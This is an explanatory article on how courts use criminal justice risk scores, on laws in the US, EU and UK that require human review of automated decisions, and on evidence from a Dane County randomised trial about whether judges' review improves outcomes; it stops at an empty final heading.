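# What criminal justice risk scores reveal about mandated human review of AI

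## What are criminal justice risk scores, and where does the judge come in?

A criminal justice risk score is a number, or a level such as low, moderate or high, that estimates how likely a person is to miss court, face a new arrest or commit another crime. The scores come from risk assessment instruments, which are statistical tools that researchers build from the records of people who went through the system earlier. Courts and parole boards across the United States use them, but a judge or board member still makes the decision. Legislators have since written the same arrangement into many laws on artificial intelligence, which require a person to make, check or be able to change a decision that an automated system informs. Mandated human review depends on that person catching the system's mistakes. American judges have worked with statistical scores for decades, so their record can be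 used to test whether people do catch them.

Much of the evidence concerns the pretrial stage, the period between arrest and the end of the case. By 2019, close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions used a pretrial instrument, according to a survey cited in *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2023), a summary from a project that helps courts adopt such tools. Many people first heard of the scores when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, claimed that a commercial instrument called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021), which defends the tools, points out that several later studies found flaws in that analysis.

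### From the jail to the judge

Suppose police in Kentucky arrested a 21-year-old man for shoplifting in 2012. He had another case still open and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he had missed a hearing the year before, but he also had a job and a settled address. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky handled such cases. After the jail booked him, a pretrial services officer, who worked for the courts, interviewed him and calculated his risk score. Within 24 hours, the officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and reported the risk level. The judge then decided, in a few minutes, whether the man would have to post money to leave jail.

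The defendant took no part in the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge. Albright listened to eight sample calls that were on the agency's website in 2019. In them, officers gave the judge the defendant's name, age and risk information, the list of charges, and an account of the incident that quoted the police report.

Elsewhere the judge may have even less contact with the case. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first release decision through an online system. They read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two, and ran any criminal history searches they wanted. In a randomly chosen share of cases, they also had the score. Nobody argued for either side. In-person bail hearings are common in other states, but they are also short. Desmarais and colleagues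 say the decision usually takes a few minutes, in a system that jails people more than 10 million times a year.

### How the points add up

The officer in Kentucky was filling in a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. It was in use from 2006 to 2013, and its final version had twelve yes-or-no questions with fixed points.

| Answer that adds points | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
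| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
| Prior misdemeanor convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
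| Prior felony convictions | 1 |
| Prior violent crime convictions | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The man in the example gets 7 points for the open case, 2 for the missed hearing and 2 for the old conviction, and his total of 11 makes him a moderate risk. If he also had a history of drug abuse and no verified income, he would reach 14 and be high risk. Officers gave the judge only the level by telephone, not the points, so the judge would hear "moderate" for this man, and also for a defendant with 6 points or one with 13.

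In July 2013 Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop it, and dozens of jurisdictions use it. The PSA needs no interview. In most places, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), staff look up nine factors in local databases. Software must then do the calculations, because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids doing them by hand, to avoid human error. The PSA yields three separate results, calculated from the following points in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

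| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offense | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Pending charge at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 | (counted above) |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
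| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The totals for missing court and for new arrest each convert to a score from 1 to 6, and 4 or more points in the last column raise a "violence flag". The shoplifting suspect's 4 points for missing court convert to a score of 4, and his 7 points for new arrest convert to a 5. He has no violence flag.

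Most instruments now in use do roughly this kind of arithmetic. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), concludes that most rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression (a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome), with the results rounded to whole numbers. The review found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, which served Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS is harder to classify because its vendor publishes little about how it works. Albright describes it as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that point to a simple additive formula.

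### Score, recommendation and decision

A separate policy determines which action to recommend to a judge for each score, so the same score can lead to different recommendations. For the PSA, local officials draw up a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision. In Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, a 4 for missing court and a 5 for new arrest lead to Release Level 3, the county's highest, which means release with weekly check-ins. The City of New Orleans recommends a detention hearing for its highest level, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the grid.

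Kentucky changed the recommendation attached to a score without changing the scoring. In May 2011, a defendant with 11 points was rated moderate risk, and the judge received no recommendation. From June 8, 2011, under a new state law, judges received a recommendation to release every low- or moderate-risk defendant without money bail. They could reject it by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk." Albright found that the recommendations changed judges' decisions.

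The legislature had in effect chosen how lenient it wanted bail to be. About 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate risk levels, but judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail before the law. Albright calculates that the state would have matched the judges' existing practice by recommending release without money bail only for scores below 4, rather than the cutoff it chose, which was below 14.

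A decision that matches the recommendation counts as adherence, whatever the judge's reason for it, and a decision that differs from it is an override. Because a recommendation combines a forecast with a policy, an override can mean two different things. The judge may be trying to correct the instrument, believing that this defendant is riskier than his score suggests. Or the judge may accept the score but want a stricter rule than the legislature chose.

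### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually report accuracy as the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the instrument gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who later missed court or was rearrested than to a randomly chosen one who did neither, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, a systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA. This means the tools put about two pairs in three, or slightly more, in the right order. Sentencing tools do about as well, but their results vary more. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, by Fazel and colleagues (2022), found values between 0.57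 and 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. Most of those studies did not report calibration, which is whether people with a predicted risk of, say, 10% reoffend about 10% of the time.

Raw appearance rates are easier for a judge to interpret than an AUC. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. Among defendants with the lowest PSA score for missing court, 90% appeared as required. The share fell with each increase in the score, to 48.5% at the highest score, 6. The scores therefore do rank defendants by risk, but a judge who assumed that everyone with a 6 would miss court would be wrong about nearly half of them.

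Violence is harder to forecast, partly because arrests for it are rare. The New Mexico study found the PSA less accurate for violent arrests, and an earlier study in the state's Bernalillo County found an AUC of only 0.57 for them. Desmarais and colleagues report that typically no more than 1% to 3% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent crime before trial. At those rates, a tool that predicted no violent arrests at all would be right at least 97% of the time but would identify none of the defendants who go on to be arrested, so the percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of a tool's usefulness.

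All these figures have two weaknesses. They cover only people whom judges released, since nobody observes what detained people would have done if released (the selective labels problem). They also rely on arrests, which partly reflect where police look for crime.

### What a judge could add

The score puts about a third of pairs in the wrong order, so a judge has room to improve on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple notation to describe the possibilities. *Y* is the outcome being predicted, such as a missed court date. The instrument's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history, and *f* is the formula that combines them. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is private information, meaning relevant facts available to the judge but not to the instrument. The last term, *ε*, is noise, which includes the judge's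 own fatigue and cues, such as a defendant's manner, that catch the judge's attention but predict little or nothing.

The case for keeping a judge rests on *U*, the information missing from the score. Examples include signs of remorse, a gang tattoo and a victim's account of threats. Designers also leave some things out on purpose or for simplicity. The Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research guide warns that a person with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA, and it tells judges to weigh the severity of the charge along with what lawyers, victims and witnesses say.

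Both *ε* and *g* itself count against this. A formula gives a pending case the same weight every time, whereas people may not combine even the recorded facts consistently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2001 experiment on bail in which a rule with just two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Discretion lets a judge use irrelevant details as well as informative ones, and theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

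How much private information a judge has also depends on the procedure. The Kentucky judge on the telephone could not see remorse or a tattoo. In Utah, Imai and colleagues obtained the files that the judges had read, so they could treat almost everything behind a decision as known. In such systems, *U* is little more than a police officer's account of the arrest.

This framework raises three questions that people often confuse: how well the instrument predicts, which the AUC answers in part; whether it predicts better than a judge working without it; and what happens when a judge sees the score. A tool can predict fairly well and still do worse than judges, or do better than judges and change nothing because they ignore it. Mandated human review depends on how people behave when they see the score, which can't be established by a validation study or by comparing the tool's predictions with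 those of judges working without it.

### What counts as correction

A high override rate does not show that review works. If recommendations are wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a judge overrides 30 of the 100 at random, the judge will on average correct 6 errors and reverse 24 sound recommendations, raising the number of wrong outcomes from 20 to 38. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides correct mistakes. A low override rate is also inconclusive, because a judge who rarely overrides may be choosing exactly the right cases.

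The useful standard is meaningful correction, which means that judges override the system mainly where it is wrong, and that their overrides improve results by the law's own goals and add no unjustified disparity. The law's goals matter because anyone can eliminate one kind of error by committing the other. A judge who jailed every defendant would prevent nearly all missed court dates, but bail is legally meant to impose the least burdensome condition that will secure appearance and public safety. A judge adds unjustified disparity by overriding more harshly for one group than for another at the same score, without a reason that bears on risk or another lawful aim.

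Judges are an unusually good group for testing this standard. Bail law gives them a narrow objective, and court records show within months whether a released defendant appeared. The samples are large, with about 131,000 Kentucky cases in Albright's study and 9,855 in the Utah trial. Judges also clearly have the authority to reject a recommendation, and with the PSA they can see every factor behind the score. Many people who review AI systems will have neither advantage, though some will have more time for each case than the few minutes a judge gets.

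## What do laws requiring human review of AI actually demand?

Laws on human review of AI vary widely in what they require of the reviewer. The weakest only require that a person take part in the decision. Stricter ones require the person to have authority to reject the system's output, or enough competence and information to judge it. A few also require the reviewer to consider other evidence in the case. Kentucky's judges, who had a few minutes on the telephone and were given a risk level without the points behind it, would meet some of these requirements but not others.

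*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world that mandate or recommend human oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned risk scores in American criminal justice or a similar tool that child welfare staff use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasises.

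Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green objects that this restriction changes nothing in courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already, and that agencies elsewhere can escape it by adding a person who approves whatever the system produces. Twelve of these laws and bills also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but the person harmed has to know about the right and use it.

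Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion, including all ten on the American tools. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and wrote that staff should override its results "as appropriate". Arnold Ventures stressed that judges do not have to follow the PSA. Both statements make the human responsible for catching errors but do not describe how to catch them.

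The remaining seven documents require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found no precise definition of that word in any of them, but he drew out three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. Several legislatures and regulators have since tried to write such elements into binding rules. (Green himself would shift the main burden from individual reviewers to the institutions that adopt algorithms.)

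### Discretion as the condition: State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is in the discretion group. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, but denied taking part in the shooting itself. His presentence report included COMPAS scores in the high-risk range, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret and he could not check the scores.

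In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and let judges keep considering COMPAS, with limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Presentence reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is proprietary and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

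The court's confidence depended on judges using their discretion when weighing each defendant's COMPAS score, as it instructed sentencing courts to do in a passage that Green quotes. The Indiana Supreme Court had taken much the same position in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), leaving trial judges to decide how much weight to give a score.

*Loomis* requires that the judge have authority over the sentence, receive some information about the tool's weaknesses and give reasons independent of the score. But the warnings don't tell a judge how far to discount a particular score, and because the formula is secret, no one in the courtroom can see which facts raised it. Independent reasons are also fairly easy to give, since almost every sentencing involves a criminal record and the seriousness of the offense. Loomis's own judge had cited other factors, and the court found them sufficient.

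### How Virginia's requirement shrank

Virginia has a statute that applies directly to judges who use risk scores, but it requires much less than its first draft did. As Delegate Hayes introduced it in January 2025, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) defined human oversight as a process in which a "qualified human decision maker reviews and approves" a tool's output before anyone uses it in a final decision. For pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole, the court or agency would have had to document that oversight, including the tool's recommendation or prediction and the reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it.

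Virginia's bill did not define "qualified". Its record-keeping rule was unusual because it required reviewers to give reasons for following a recommendation as well as for overriding one. Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to give a reason only when they rejected a recommendation. Virginia would have had a record of reviewers' stated reasons in both kinds of case.

On January 17, four days after House Bill No. 1642 was formally introduced, the House Committee for Courts of Justice proposed a substitute that removed the qualified reviewer, the approval step and the records. The substitute instead provided that a tool's output could not be the "sole basis" for a criminal justice decision and that a human had to make the final decision. *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), the version both chambers then passed, kept this limit in slightly different words. It also reserved each decision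 to the judicial officer or other person responsible for it, and left the use of any tool open to any legal challenge the law already allowed.

Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back with amendments. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), an article in the court reporters' trade press, says their national association had approached his office about the bill. It describes his recommendation as "requiring human oversight". The House accepted the changes 96 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0 on April 2, according to the political tracking site VPAP. The law took effect on July 1, 2025.

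The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) now forbids any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". This wording replaced the ban on decisions based solely on a tool's output, so the amendment arguably weakened the protection it was supposed to add. The earlier wording would have prohibited a magistrate from detaining everyone above a certain score and considering nothing else, but the enacted wording might allow it because a human was involved.

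The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks. A judge nearly always hears the charge and can cite it as a second basis for the decision, so the earlier limit would have been hard to enforce. The enacted section still gives the decision to the judicial officer, which implies authority to reject a score. But it does not require the officer to have any particular competence, know the tool, consider other evidence or give reasons.

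The enacted section keeps a version of the right to object, although *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a summary for legislators by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, reported that the Governor's amendments would remove it. The enacted version covers challenges to the use of a "recommendation or prediction" and no longer mentions the use of the tool itself. Both the original and enacted versions preserve only objections that other law already permits.

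### Europe: from "solely" to "meaningful"

Many of the restrictions on solely automated decisions follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

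Article 22 does not describe what the human has to do. European data protection authorities tried to clarify this in 2018 with guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and that the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office added in 2020 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it.

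The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. Article 22 can therefore still apply to the score even when a person makes the final decision. A separate EU directive covers criminal law enforcement and similarly restricts solely automated decisions.

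The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 5, 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act adopts the idea behind the earlier guidance but still does not define "meaningful". Anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also settle the question for particular kinds of case by regulation.

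The same reform made it easier for organisations to automate decisions. Most automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Whether a human was meaningfully involved therefore determines which safeguards apply, but rarely whether the organisation may automate the decision.

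### The EU AI Act: oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, attaches duties to "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. These include tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, with some conditions, and tools that help judicial authorities research facts and law and apply the law to a case. A bail or sentencing instrument that met the Act's definition of AI would probably fall into one of these groups.

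Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
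- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them.

These demands are more detailed than those in the GDPR or Virginia's law, but they concern what the overseer is able to do. Neither article generally requires a person to examine each output or the evidence behind it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

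The word "solely" also appears in the Act's list of banned practices, which has applied since February 2025. The Act bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deferred them to December 2, 2027. There is therefore no record of how courts or regulators interpret "effectively" or what they count as enough competence.

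### California: human involvement as a way out

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on January 1, 2027. They cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, according to *A view from DC*, a comparison for privacy professionals (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A system does so when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

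"Human involvement" has its own three-part test. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. As written, the standard is demanding and includes most of what Green found in the documents that call for meaningful oversight.

If a business meets the test, these rules don't cover its system, so they don't require it to notify people before using the system, explain the output or offer an alternative. If it fails the test, it must do these things, and in many cases must either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules therefore reward a business for having a reviewer, but only if the reviewer actually does the analysis.

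The regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and only to decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. They therefore do not cover a judge setting bail.

### Colorado: a definition of meaningful review

Colorado has gone further in defining the review itself. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the Governor signed on May 14, 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The new act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

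It covers systems whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the person. If the decision goes against someone, that person can request a "meaningful human review". The organisation has to designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and this reviewer must:

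- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- "not default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it

This definition covers authority, competence, information and evidence. The ban on defaulting to the output goes further, because it concerns how the reviewer thinks. It is also the hardest part to verify, because the file may show the same result whether the reviewer confirmed a decision after careful study or out of habit.

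An organisation must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so people who don't get a review cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the problem first, if a fix seems possible. Some insurers and health care organisations are fully or partially exempt.

The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, but not criminal justice. If a screening program rejects a Colorado tenant, the tenant may be entitled to have a trained reviewer look at primary evidence. The act gives no such right to a defendant whom a judge detains after seeing a risk score.

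### Colorado's implementing rules

The act left much of the detail to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on August 11. The draft required a reviewer who had not made the original decision and, where feasible, did not work under the person who had. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The system could not assist in the review. The organisation had to give the person specific reasons for the result and keep a record of the reviewer's training, the evidence available and the time of the review.

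Under the draft, an organisation would also decide whether a review was "commercially reasonable" by weighing factors such as the harm to the person, whether the harm could be reversed, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. An organisation that refused a review would have to prove its case with specific evidence. Review would be presumed reasonable where the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need.

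Two examples in the draft show how much the required review could vary. In one, a property company declines to renew a lease because its system counted rental violations that the tenant had been cleared of. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence, because rerunning the system would repeat the mistake. In the other, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as designed, sees that the credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without looking further. This second review is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence.

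The draft treated a full reversal of a decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. Reversal alone is a poor test, because the original decision may have been sound.

After the department circulated a revised draft on October 6, the dispute centred on when a system influences a decision. The draft presumed that a system had influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer might reach the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw is right that adherence to a score does not by itself show that the score changed the decision. But only the organisation is likely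 to have evidence of how its employee reached the decision, which is a reason to make it produce that evidence.

Crenshaw also complained that the draft's rules on review went beyond the act, which he said requires only a trained person with authority to override. His description leaves out half of the act's definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the output and not default to it. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations instead urged the department to strengthen the rules.

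The attorney general adopted final rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. As Staney quotes them, the rules presume that a score or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. An employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the decision-maker considered, how much time that person had and whether they had authority to disagree.

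In Colorado, human review can matter both before and after a decision. Careful independent judgment beforehand may help an organisation show that its system had no material influence, which would take it outside the act. If the act does apply, a person who gets an adverse decision can ask for review.

Litigation makes the timetable a little uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was on hold after the AI company xAI sued in April over the earlier Colorado law. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still treated January 1, 2027 as the start of compliance. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general has said early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

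### The requirements compared

The table sets out what each law itself provides, leaving aside guidance and draft rules.

| Law | Covers criminal courts? | Authority to reject the output | Competence | Information about the system | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* (2016) | Yes, Wisconsin sentencing | Yes | Not specified | Written warnings | Other factors must support the sentence |
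| Virginia § 19.2-11.14 (2025) | Yes | Implied, since the officer makes the decision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| GDPR Article 22 (2018) | No, a separate directive applies | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| UK Articles 22A–22D (2026) | No, separate rules apply | Part of "meaningful", undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Yes, for high-risk uses | Yes | Competence and training | Capacities and limitations | Not specified |
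| California regulations (from January 2027) | No | Yes | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Only as needed to interpret it | Any other relevant information |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No | Yes | Training | Purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors | Relevant, available primary evidence |

Among the American laws, those for businesses and benefit offices have the most detailed requirements, and Virginia's law for judges has the fewest. Legislators may have assumed that judges, unlike a landlord's employee, already have the necessary training and independence, and a duty to hear evidence. That assumption is plausible for a contested sentencing hearing but less convincing for a first bail decision, where the judge may have only a charge, a score and a paragraph written by a police officer.

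The reviewers also come in at different stages. In Virginia and Wisconsin, whenever a court uses a risk score, the judge sees it before making the original decision. A Colorado reviewer usually reviews a decision that someone else has already made, and only if the affected person asks. That person can supply new evidence and point to a particular mistake, as the tenant did in the draft rules. A judge looking at a new defendant's risk score has to work out whether there is a mistake at all.

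## How often do judges follow the scores, and do decisions improve?

Counting how often reviewers follow a system's recommendations shows little by itself about whether they rubber-stamp them, because a judge would often have made the same decision without the score.

A judge who never sees a tool's recommendations can still appear to follow most of them. Suppose the tool recommends release in 80% of cases and the judge releases 80% of defendants. If the judge's decisions are unrelated to the tool's recommendations, the two will match on release in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and on detention in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68%. If the release rate were 90% for each, they would match in 82% of cases.

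Real judges probably agree with instruments more often than this, because both use factors such as open cases and missed court dates. An adherence rate of 75% could therefore come from a judge who relies on the score in difficult cases or from one who ignores it. To tell which, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided without the score.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, and Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners, the judicial officers who hold first hearings there, decided whether each person could leave jail on a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or had to deposit cash bail (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

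A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, staff gave the commissioner a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. If it was odd, the commissioner decided without the printout. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

The recommendation came from a local formula that combined the scores with county policy and resources, and commissioners could ignore it. They also had a police officer's sworn statement in every case, and lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job, family or record, so they often had more private information than a Kentucky judge on the phone.

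PBS Wisconsin reported on one such decision from 2018. A man faced several misdemeanor charges and had missed court once before, and the PSA recommended a signature bond with no conditions. Commissioner Brian Asmus thought it was a "close call" and followed the recommendation. The man came to court two months later but broke his promise that October. This case doesn't show whether the score influenced Asmus, who might have chosen a signature bond anyway.

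Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. They used only first arrests, to reduce the chance that a PSA in one case would affect the decision in another. The table gives the counts from a 2024 version of their paper.

| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA and commissioner both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
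| PSA and commissioner both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Share of decisions that matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Commissioners matched the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time when they had not seen it. Seeing it raised the figure by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is the best measure of the PSA's influence. If their decisions had been unrelated to the PSA, they would still have matched it in about 57% of cases, given how often commissioners chose signature bonds and how often the PSA recommended them. The rest of the agreement when commissioners had not seen the PSA presumably arose because their decisions and its recommendations both depended on the same criminal records.

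Judges who had not seen the PSA made decisions that matched it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this as the rate for judges who had seen it.

The trial is also relevant to a disputed presumption in Colorado's draft rules, which treated a decision-maker's agreement with an output they had reviewed as a sign that the output influenced the decision. In Dane County, about nine in ten of the decisions that matched the PSA's recommendation would have matched it even if the commissioner had not seen the PSA, assuming that seeing it led few commissioners to decide against its recommendation.

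Most overrides were lenient. Commissioners who saw the PSA rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond. The PSA had almost no effect on how many people had to post money (705 people in each group, with and without the PSA, got a signature bond), but it slightly changed which people did.

### Testing whether the decisions improved

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A commissioner could require cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided rearrest on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was rearrested. Court records show which signature bonds were mistakes, but because of the selective labels problem, they don't show which cash bail requirements were unnecessary.

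Random assignment solves part of the problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would avoid a new arrest on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is recorded as a success, or needless cash bail. If the share of successes is one percentage point higher in one group, the share of needless cash bail must be about one point lower in that group. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the PSA changed each kind of error, even though they cannot count the total number of errors.

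Figures from Imai and colleagues' first analysis of the trial show how this works for new arrests. Without the PSA, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and avoided a new arrest. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%, or about 1.1 points. Adding the two gives 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases.

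That change is too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between the cases, and found no statistically significant change in either kind of error or in the total. They also found none when they looked separately at men, women, white people and non-white people. The 2024 version reports the same result for missed court dates and violent arrests.

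The lack of a significant change does not prove that nothing changed. The authors describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a simple calculation from the earlier counts gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in either direction. The first year's data could therefore have missed a reduction of several errors per 100 cases, which would have been a worthwhile benefit.

The researchers also checked whether the PSA made overrides more accurate. For example, in cases where it recommended cash bail, they compared how often commissioners in each group gave a signature bond to someone who then stayed out of trouble. Again they found no clear improvement.

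### Results from the whole trial

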